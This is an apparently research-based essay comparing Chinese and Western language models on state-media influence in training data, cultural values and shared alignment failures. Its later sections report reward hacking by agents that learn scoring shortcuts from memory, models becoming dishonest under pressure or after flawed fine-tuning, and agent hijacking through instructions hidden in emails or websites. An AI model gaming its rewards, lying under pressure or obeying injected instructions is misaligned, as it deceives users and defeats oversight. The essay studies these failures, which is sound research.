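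In countries with little press freedom, as measured by Reporters Without Borders, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freer, this difference was smaller or absent, and some models were less favourable in the national language than in English. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, so answers in these languages aren't simply more favourable to every government.

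The result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, people there may be afraid to criticise the government online, which would change the training text even if newspapers printed no state-scripted articles. That would still be state influence, but of a different kind from copied news.

Most of these tests used models from 2023 to early 2025. Using the newest models available when the paper appeared, Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation study, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the study of 37 countries. They report that the results held.

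### Counting websites instead of copied text

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, taken from FineWeb, a pair of open corpora built from Common Crawl. State media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, about an eighth of the rate Waight and colleagues found. This low share seems at first to contradict the finding that state text is common in Chinese training data.

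The two projects counted different things. Li and colleagues extracted pages from a list of state outlets' websites. They didn't count copies elsewhere, such as a Xinhua article on a machine manufacturer's website. Waight and colleagues looked for the wording on any site. Only 12.2% of their matching documents came from known government and news sites, and 12.2% of their 1.64% figure is also 0.2%. The exact agreement is partly luck, since the corpora and the lists of sites differ, but the two results are clearly compatible.

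State media make up a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. The Uyghur pages don't all come from Beijing, because the dataset counts editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as government-controlled outlets. Controlled outlets produced 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, but that group also includes Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds.

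Among English-language state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues identify two main causes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets stayed about the same. From late 2024, publishers increasingly blocked web crawlers, and independent outlets blocked them far more often than controlled ones. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

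By mid-2024 controlled outlets supplied about 60% of the pages. If the number of pages from these outlets had then stayed constant, the number of independent pages would have had to fall by about 89% for the controlled outlets' share to reach 93%. A government can therefore gain a larger share of the training data without publishing more when independent outlets leave.

However, the 93% is a share of state media only, and state media fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. The dataset also leaves out most privately owned newspapers, because it includes private outlets only if a government has captured them.

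Few of these pages come from China, which supplied 2.35 million of the English ones, compared with 8.26 million from Russia and 15.7 million from American outlets. Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 classification to every year, which had just moved the American government's foreign broadcasters from independent to controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on this change.

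State media can also influence a model after training, through web search, and cleaning the training data would not prevent this. Li and colleagues gave four Western models state-media articles to consult before answering questions about disputed territories. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model had received, especially when the articles were in English. In 8 of 16 tests, the answers agreed less with Wikipedia than when the models had no articles, and in only 2 did they agree more.

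### The same words in two scripts

Comparing Chinese with English has a weakness, because the two languages differ in many other ways. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing prompts in simplified and traditional Chinese characters. The prompts had the same words and grammar, but most writing in traditional characters comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the internet is freer than in mainland China.

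For example, when the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, the answer described their language, festivals and farming, and ended with a vague remark about tense relations with the Han majority. The answer in traditional characters described surveillance, camps and forced assimilation, and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

To see whether such differences were common, Ahmed and colleagues asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of 500 political prisoners. As a control, they asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They compared how often the models refused, how opinionated the answers were, whether a classifier labelled the answers as censored text, and how closely word embeddings linked the subjects to positive or negative words.

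They found evidence of what they call censorship bias in every model. The case is weaker once the control questions are taken into account. The table counts the models, out of seven, with a statistically significant difference between the scripts when the prompt was in Chinese. The last column leaves out models that also showed a difference for ordinary nouns:

| Measure | Sensitive subjects | Ordinary nouns | Sensitive subjects only |
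|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Opinionated answers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers labelled as censored | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Word embeddings | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Refusals, which look like the best evidence of mainland censorship, were often more frequent in traditional characters than in simplified ones. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones. Ahmed and colleagues counted any difference between the scripts as possible evidence, but more refusals in the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong are not clearly a result of mainland censorship and could come from uneven safety training.

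The classifier's results were mixed too. Ahmed and colleagues trained it to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, and it also correctly labelled 91% of a set of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models, it labelled more of the simplified Chinese answers as censored than the traditional Chinese ones. For the two Claude models, it labelled almost none of the simplified answers as censored but many of the traditional ones.

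These results suggest that the script affects some Western models' answers on sensitive subjects, but they don't establish how much of the effect comes from censorship. Ahmed and colleagues accept that cultural differences, or the amount of training text in each script, could also contribute. Comparing the scripts may also miss some state influence, because in the Llama 2 experiment, articles in simplified characters also made the answers in traditional characters more favourable to Beijing.

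### Shared text and different answers

Chinese and Western models learn about Chinese politics partly from the same sources. Ahmed and colleagues found that Common Crawl, where both Chinese and Western developers get text, contains material from 325 of 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. Some Chinese developers, such as ChuXin's, have also trained models on part of CulturaX.

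The shared text hasn't made the models equally favourable to Beijing. When Waight and colleagues put their questions about China to DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-4o, R1 gave the more favourable answer 99% of the time, in both Chinese and English. This figure doesn't measure how much the answers differed, and GPT-4o judged them, including its own. But if state media in the training text were the main influence on both models, we would expect a much less one-sided result. The comparison fits the evidence that DeepSeek's later training accounts for much of its models' political behaviour.

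If a Chinese and a Western model both praise China's legislature in Chinese, they may have learned the praise from the same state media text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the praise is deserved. Asking the Western model in English only partly solves this, because the answers in the Llama 2 experiment changed in English too.

This problem mainly concerns Chinese politics. Documents about football and the weather contained no more state wording than the average Chinese page. None of these studies tested whether state media affect a model's answers about medicine, programming or mathematics.

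## Whether values differ outside Chinese politics

Chinese and Western models answer differently about Xinjiang, but they mostly give similar answers to questions about morality, family and personal freedom. In the largest comparison, models from both China and the United States resembled American survey respondents more than Chinese ones. Some tests find large differences, but these are often between individual models or between answers in Chinese and English, and they don't consistently separate Chinese models from Western ones.

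### How researchers measure a model's values

Researchers look for consistent leanings in a model's answers in four main ways:

| Method | Example | What a difference between two models would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | Rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10 | They judge the same acts differently | Translations differ, and models may refuse |
| Moral dilemmas | Decide whether to assist a suicide | They give competing duties different weight | Nearly every model agrees on easy cases |
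| Forced choices | Choose between a kayak for yourself and a 10% fall in global poverty | They rank outcomes differently | An indifferent model may always pick the same letter |
| Free writing | Write a metaphor about time | They tend towards different ideas | Similar wording doesn't prove a similar outlook |

Surveys have the advantage that thousands of people have already answered their questions, but those questions aren't always identical across languages. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), native speakers compared translations of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, with the English version. The mainland China version lacked 18 questions and worded two others differently. One of those two, about when an act is justifiable, omitted the words "for a man".

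*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that changes in a prompt's format can affect a model's answers more than culture affects people's answers.

Dilemmas are useful only if they are hard enough to divide the models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models from four American companies answered confidently that drivers should avoid pedestrians but gave uncertain answers about assisted suicide. Bladon and Bent tested Chinese and Western models on disputes that resemble dilemmas, but these disputes concern relations between countries, so the answers reveal little about private morality.

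### Twenty models and two surveys

Haslett and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and ten American ones, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. One was a 36-item questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are ever justifiable. Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the moral questionnaire and about 5,200 for the other questions, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

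They rescaled each set of ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings. The similarity between a model and a person is then

similarity = average over all questions of (model's rescaled rating × person's rescaled rating)

Similarity here is the ordinary correlation. For example, a person who rates three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model that rates them 3, 4 and 5 have a similarity of 1, because they put the acts in the same order with the same spacing.

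All the models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175 and did not differ significantly between Chinese and American models.

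The moral questionnaire is a weaker test of whether a model has "Chinese" values, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model that answered exactly like the average Chinese participant would have appeared slightly American. However, all 20 models leaned much further towards Americans than that, and the World Values Survey questions did separate the two nationalities as expected.

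A few subjects account for much of the gap. Americans and the models rated statements about care for others much higher than Chinese participants did, and removing those statements would shrink the gap on the moral questionnaire by about a third. On the other survey, Americans and the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

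Refusals here didn't follow a model's country of origin, unlike refusals on Chinese politics. Five models refused at least one World Values Survey question all 20 times they were asked it without an assigned nationality. Three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two were Chinese (ERNIE 4.5 and a small DeepSeek model). The researchers had to leave these five out of the main comparison on that survey, so it covers 15 models.

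They also varied the prompt language and told some models that they were Chinese or American. The table shows how much more closely a model's answers matched people's when each factor matched the people's own country:

| Factor | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Nationality assigned in the prompt | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Prompt language | 0.017 | 0.042 |

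The language of the prompt mattered four or five times as much as the developer's country, but its effect was still small. Switching from English to Chinese makes a model more similar to Chinese respondents and less similar to Americans, so it narrows the gap by twice the figure in the table. On the World Values Survey, that would narrow the gap of 0.30 by 0.084.

The effect of the developer's country is also fragile. On the moral questionnaire, it was statistically significant only when the analysis included prompts that assigned a nationality.

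### Cultural dimensions

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed a widely used survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave it to two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI. They calculated each dimension from four of the 24 questions. For power distance, the formula is

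PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and C is a constant that adjusts the scale to run from 0 to 100. They then added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's. They considered a model strongly aligned with a country if the total was 90 or less, an average of 15 points per dimension.

These are the distances from the United States when the models answered in English without an assigned country. The figure for GPT-4.1 is calculated from the total for all six models:

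| Model | Developer | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 76.25 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 76.75 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 155 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 191.75 |

The OpenAI models differ far more from one another on this measure than DeepSeek-V3 differs from GPT-5. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and assigned country. GPT-4.1, an American model, matched China most closely, with a distance of 89.25 when asked in Chinese.

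The scores are sensitive to small changes in a model's answers. If its average answer to question 7 rises by half a point, its power distance score rises by 17.5. The prompt can also change which country a model is closer to. When asked in English, GPT-4 was 127.75 from China and 191.75 from the United States. When Luther and Brown assigned it to the United States, it was 189.25 from China and 124.75 from the United States.

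Luther and Brown also reworded the questions so that models would answer them, asking how "the average person" feels instead of how the model feels. A model that answers in English may be describing the average American without sharing that person's values. The results may therefore partly measure which population a model describes.

A different test better supports the diversity view. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) derives Hofstede scores from statements made for debates. It finds that Qwen is close to Chinese values on every dimension, and that Qwen and DeepSeek together reflect them closely. But DeepSeek scored close to the American models on power distance and higher than any other model tested on indulgence, another of Hofstede's dimensions. The two Chinese models therefore differed from each other on some of the dimensions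 that should distinguish Chinese models from American ones.

This comparison used each model's "native" language. If Qwen answered in Chinese and GPT in English, a difference between them could come from the language rather than the model. Haslett and colleagues asked every model in both languages and tested many more models, so their result is better evidence about Chinese models in general, although debate statements may reveal leanings that ratings from 1 to 10 do not.

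### The developer's country and the prompt language

Hu and colleagues separated the two influences by testing one Chinese and one American text model, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in both languages. They used eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology and ran each 100 times for every combination of model and language. For the landscape-drawing task, they used the companies' image generators, iRAG-1.0 and DALL-E 3.

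In one task, the model picks the two words that belong together from a set of three, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog". East Asians tend to pair things by relationship (seagull and sky), while Americans tend to pair them by category (seagull and dog). In another task, the model rates possible reasons why an employee keeps arriving late.

The table gives effect sizes (differences measured in standard deviations) for the tasks where the paper reports them for both influences:

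| Measure | People who score higher | Developer that scored higher | Language that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | East Asians | Baidu (2.42) | English (0.36) |
| Objects drawn in a landscape | East Asians | OpenAI (1.01) | Chinese (0.49) |
| Pairing by relationship | East Asians | OpenAI (1.38) | No clear difference (0.03) |
| Explaining lateness by the group or situation | East Asians | Baidu (1.14) | Chinese (0.34) |
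| Explaining lateness by the individual | Americans | Baidu (0.27) | English (0.23) |
| Wanting to feel excited | Americans | Baidu (1.85) | English (0.93) |

On all six measures, the difference between the two companies' models was larger than the effect of language, but it matched the human pattern on only two. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither the developer's country nor the prompt language gives a model a human culture. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported a result that agrees with one of theirs. ChatGPT consistently leaned towards "Eastern" thinking on a three-item test of this kind.

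The large effect sizes can be misleading because one model's repeated answers vary much less than answers from 100 different people, so a small gap between averages can produce a large effect size. On the group explanations for lateness, for example, the models averaged 3.17 and 2.81 on a seven-point scale, a gap of 0.36 points, and the effect size was 1.14.

Hu and colleagues found that the developer mattered most, while Haslett and colleagues found that it hardly mattered, but the studies compared different numbers of models. Hu and colleagues used only one model per country, so they couldn't separate the effect of being Chinese from everything else that distinguishes ERNIE from GPT-4o. Haslett and colleagues averaged over ten models from each country, so the peculiarities of individual models largely cancelled out, and little difference between the countries remained.

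The difference most likely to be real is in collectivism, the priority people give to the group. ERNIE gave more weight to group explanations. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Karinshak and colleagues (2024) and Fenech-Borg and colleagues (2025) in which Chinese models scored higher on collectivism and American ones on individualism. Haslett and colleagues describe a similar result from Xuelin Liu and others (2024), who compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with ChatGLM-2 and Ernie. That study used only those four models, all now old, and only 30 people, all Chinese university students.

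Language has a clearer effect on advice about customs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports R1's answers to a question about how to take blessings from elders before an auspicious task. The English answer covered several cultures' practices, the Chinese answer kept to Chinese customs, and the Hindi answer drew on Indian traditions. These are individual examples, but they suggest that changing the language may produce a more distinctively Chinese answer than changing the model.

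### Whether preferences grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to see whether models have a consistent ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They described each outcome x by an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the numbers that best fitted the model's answers according to

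P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming about 84%. So if one outcome's average value is one unit higher than the other's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose that outcome about 84% of the time.

The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because the order can decide the answer. For example, when offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was labeled option A. With $10,000 it chose the money in either order, and with $1,000 it chose the car. This suggests that GPT-4o chose A when it was indifferent between the outcomes. If so, averaging the two orders correctly records the preference as 50–50.

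More capable models had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining on overlapping data is the cause, but they did not test this. Part of the increase may also come from better measurement, because the weaker models chose less consistently. If two models have identical preferences but half the variation in each one's measured values is noise, the correlation between their measured values will be only 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the models' preferences have not changed.

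The paper also provides limited evidence about China. It lists 14 versions of Alibaba's Qwen but no models from other Chinese companies, and it doesn't report the similarity between Chinese and Western models separately. Preferences were stable across changes in wording, answer labels and prompt language (seven languages, including Chinese), but these checks covered only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so they don't establish that Qwen's preferences are equally stable.

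Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This counts against the idea that models favour their developer's country. GPT-4o may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

Stated preferences also predict some of what models write. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models answered with their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

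### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity between lists. The maximum similarity score is 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

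The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so it was almost as similar to an American model as to another Chinese one. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will naturally resemble each other. Even when two such answers expressed different ideas, they typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold in the original study. An average of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o usually give answers that express the same idea.

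Some of the similarity remains after this correction. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. In their own test, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but the rest used many other images. Changing the prompt also reliably increased variety. However, nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it isn't clear how unusual this much similarity is. All 15 models in the new test came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

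The missing human baseline matters less when comparing countries, because the request itself should raise DeepSeek-V3's similarity to Qwen-Max (0.82) and to GPT-4o (0.81) by about the same amount. The small difference between the two scores is therefore still informative. But these are only two pairs, and Jiang and colleagues used only English requests. Similar advertisements for phone cases are also weak evidence of similar values. A request for advice about caring for elderly parents would be a better test, particularly in Chinese.

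### Where the shared values might come from

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why Chinese models give answers closer to those of Americans, because developers don't publish their training data. They suggest that the large share of English in web text is one cause, and that distillation may be another.

They also point to the common practice of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Avoiding harm is closely related to care, the subject on which the models most resembled Americans. Chinese and American models could therefore give similar survey answers even if their developers did not intend to teach American values. Chinese content rules, which mainly list what to avoid, would do little to prevent this.

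Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this training may also hide differences. When they asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, its average rating was 5, the maximum, in all 100 runs. They attribute this to the manner of an eager assistant rather than a cultural preference for calm. If they are right, a survey partly measures how each company trained its assistant to sound.

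Haslett et al. and Hu et al. tested only finished models, so Chinese and Western base models might differ more than these results suggest. Researchers could test this by giving the same moral questions to both groups of base models and to their finished versions. If only the base models differed, post-training would be the likely cause of the finished models' similarity.

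## Whether Chinese and Western models share alignment failures

If similar training makes Chinese and Western models give similar answers about divorce or loyalty, it may also make them misbehave in similar ways. When researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tempted 11 models to take the same kinds of shortcut, most Chinese and Western models failed at similar rates, but one American model never failed. It is harder to tell whether models fail in the same cases. Some evidence also suggests that political training gave DeepSeek's R1 a failure of its own.

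### Why the failures might be shared

Developers reward models for high scores, but a score only roughly measures what the developer wants. If an automatic test checks whether a program prints the right number, a model can pass by writing a program that prints the number without calculating it, and training then reinforces the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training on long tasks may make it worse, because a single score after a hundred steps doesn't show which steps were shortcuts.

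Chinese developers also face reward hacking. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it in agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks).

Human approval is also an imperfect reward. In the Shanghai laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models are easy to talk out of their opinions. They blame training that rewards models for pleasing users, which conflicts with resisting manipulative users. Developers in both countries train models on human preferences, so both groups of models could share this weakness.

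Training text may also contribute. Both groups of models were probably trained on many of the same stories and forum posts about machines that deceive their makers, and a model trained to continue text might imitate that behavior. Liu and colleagues recommend removing "malign narratives" from training data for this reason. Their recommendation is a precaution and doesn't establish how much such stories affect a model.

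Chinese content rules mostly do not address these causes, since the 31 risks they list include false information but not deceiving the user or gaming a test. But the rules may encourage dishonesty. Alibaba's Qwen3 models could often recognise their own censored answers as false, so a developer who rewards such answers may be teaching a model to say things it can tell are untrue. If the model then does the same on other subjects, political training would change its alignment failures.

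Distillation might spread habits between Chinese and Western models, because a model trained on another's answers can learn its behavior as well as facts. However, R1's censorship passed only imperfectly to the models that DeepSeek distilled from it. In addition, a developer who wants a Western model's coding ability may collect only its answers about code, which would include few examples of how it behaves when it could cheat.

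The conclusion could be false even if every step holds, because companies write their own training examples and scoring rules. These can leave different flaws in their models, and one company may correct a flaw that the others leave in place.

### Forty cases and eleven models

The Shanghai researchers tested what happens when an agent learns from its own successes. The agent keeps a long-term memory of actions that earned good feedback and uses them as a guide when it meets a similar task. A shortcut that once earned a high score can then become a habit, even though the model's weights haven't changed. For example, a customer-service agent whose refunds earned good ratings might start giving refunds to people who only asked a question.

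Liu and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and measured how often each model acted unsafely with and without such memories. They looked particularly for agents whose reasoning sounded helpful while their actions exploited the scoring. Each field apparently had ten cases, since all the rates are multiples of 10%. The overall figures below are averages of the four fields.

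| Model | Developer | Unsafe without memories (%) | With memories (%) | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 20 | 77.5 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | 12.5 | 77.5 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 12.5 | 77.5 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 12.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
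| Grok 4 | xAI | 12.5 | 75 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 12.5 | 72.5 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 10 | 67.5 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 15 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 10 | 62.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With memories, the seven Chinese models failed in 73.6% of cases on average and the four Western ones in 53.8%. Claude accounts for nearly all of this difference. Without it, the Western average is 71.7%. The remaining differences between models are small for a test of this size, since GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 are only six cases apart.

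These results support the argument that Chinese and Western models are both vulnerable to badly designed rewards. In customer service, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 gave no unsafe responses without memories and only unsafe responses with them. A safety reminder in the prompt is unlikely to be enough, since Liu and colleagues describe the protection it gives as superficial.

Claude's result supports the counter-argument. It was tested on the same cases and never failed, so a capable model can avoid this failure. Claude's post-training is a likely reason, although its pretraining also differs. But Claude differed from OpenAI's and Google's models as much as from the Chinese ones, so this is a difference between companies rather than countries.

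The test also casts some doubt on the idea that distillation makes Chinese models behave like Western ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's answers. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2 failed in 65% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 75%. The companies may not have trained these two models on Claude's answers, or the answers may have come from older versions of Claude that lacked this restraint. If neither is true, the models learned skills from Claude but not its restraint.

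Both the memories and the cases were artificial, and a company might never give an agent a memory full of rewarded shortcuts. The laboratory showed little sign of favouring its own country's models, since the safest model was American and the least safe was Chinese.

### What similar rates leave open

Two models can fail equally often without ever failing together. If each fails in 40% of scenarios, they may have no failures in common, or they may fail in exactly the same scenarios. The share in which both fail can therefore be anything from 0% to 40%. It would be 16% if the failures were independent. In general,

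p1 + p2 − 1 ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of p1 and p2

where p1 and p2 are the two failure rates, and P(both) can't be below zero.

GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 each failed in five of the ten medical cases. If they failed in the same five, Kimi would offer no protection against GPT-5.2's mistakes, but each may instead have failed in the five that the other handled safely.

When the rates are very high, the limits are much tighter. Gemini 3 Pro failed in every medical case, so it must have failed in all eight that GLM-4.7 got wrong. Applying the limits to each field separately, and assuming ten cases per field with one result per case, gives these ranges for four pairs. The last column is the correlation r from the joint-failure formula:

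| Pair | Failures out of 40 | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7 | 31 and 32 | 27 to 29 | 24.8 | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 25 and 29 | 21 to 25 | 18.1 | 0.33 to 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | 31 and 30 | 23 to 26 | 23.3 | −0.03 to 0.38 |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max | 32 and 29 | 24 to 29 | 23.2 | 0.11 to 0.81 |

The first two pairs each combine an American and a Chinese model, and the failures within each pair must be positively correlated. The American pair's correlation could be lower than either of these, so pairing models from different countries did not guarantee less correlated failures in this test than pairing models from the same country.

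The correlation comes largely from the choice of scenarios. Nearly all the models failed throughout the customer service scenarios and did better in finance. A test with only medical or financial cases might give a much lower correlation, or none. The averages also can't show whether the models fail on the same cases within a field, because that requires the result of every case.

### Dishonesty and flawed training data

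Liu and colleagues also tested whether the same bad training makes different models dishonest. They trained three Chinese open-weight models (Qwen3-235B, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and Tencent's Hunyuan) and Google's Gemma 3, each on answers about mathematics, programming or medicine that contained errors.

The researchers measured dishonesty with a test called MASK, which first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, then pressures it to state something else. A model is dishonest by this measure if it contradicts its earlier answer, but only mistaken if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

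Training on flawed answers made all four models considerably more dishonest, including on subjects unrelated to the errors. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples causes bad behaviour in other areas. Subtle errors were often about as harmful as severe ones, and for Seed-OSS they were sometimes worse.

The researchers mixed flawed medical answers into ordinary training examples in different proportions. Even when only 1% of the data was flawed, Qwen3-235B's dishonesty rate was about 30 percentage points higher than the original model's, and Seed-OSS's was about 24 points higher. Because the researchers compared the trained models with the originals, these increases also include any effect of the ordinary examples.

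In another experiment, the models learned from conversations that simulated users had rated. Models trained on ratings from biased users, who rewarded answers that suited them, became more dishonest than models trained on normal users' ratings, even though none of the training data was deliberately false. The effect was stronger when the models imitated the favoured conversations directly than when they learned from preferences.

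These experiments support the claim that Chinese and Western models share a mechanism of failure, though Gemma was the only Western model tested. They don't show that the released models share failures, because the researchers gave all four models the same flawed data. Alibaba and Google presumably make different mistakes in their own training data, and the resulting behavior may differ too.

Liu and colleagues summarise earlier results from the same laboratory that are better evidence for the counter-argument. About 83% of models gave way to pressure, but honesty varied widely between model families, even among models of similar size and accuracy. Larger models and better reasoners weren't reliably more honest. The researchers suspect that architecture, pretraining data and alignment methods all contribute to these differences.

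A developer can also reduce one of these weaknesses on its own. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of how people with different personalities responded. They then had eight Chinese and Western models try to change the retrained models' opinions. The average change in opinion fell by about 60% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one, and the training did not harm general ability. If only some companies adopt such training, their models will fail in different situations from their competitors'.

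### Security tests and risk ratings

American government tests do show a gap between Chinese and American models in resistance to attackers. CAISI, the federal centre that tested political answers, has also studied agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, website or code repository. An agent that reads them may leak the user's data or run malicious code. NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to these attacks than leading American models.

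Hijacking differs from the failures in the Shanghai tests because an outsider causes it. A model can follow a hidden instruction without any tendency of its own to lie or cheat. The gap is still evidence that post-training matters, since models trained more heavily against attacks should resist them better.

A later result suggests that the gap is not a fixed national difference. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, and they allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks.

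Failure rates alone don't show whether two models fail on the same attacks. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 5 succeed against an American model and 50 succeed against a Chinese model. If the 50 include all 5 that succeed against the American model, adding the Chinese model provides no protection against those 5.

Broad risk ratings are even less useful for identifying shared failures, because two models may get the same rating for different reasons. The first edition of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), put every recent model it tested in a green or yellow zone. Green means that normal monitoring is enough, and yellow means that a model needs stronger safeguards. No model reached the red zone, where developers should stop development or deployment.

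Concordia AI published a report in May 2026 whose headline finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of its monitoring platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. We would expect an industry-wide trend if developers share methods and incentives, but an index can rise for two models even if they never fail in the same ways.

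### Studies that measure shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 exam questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time.

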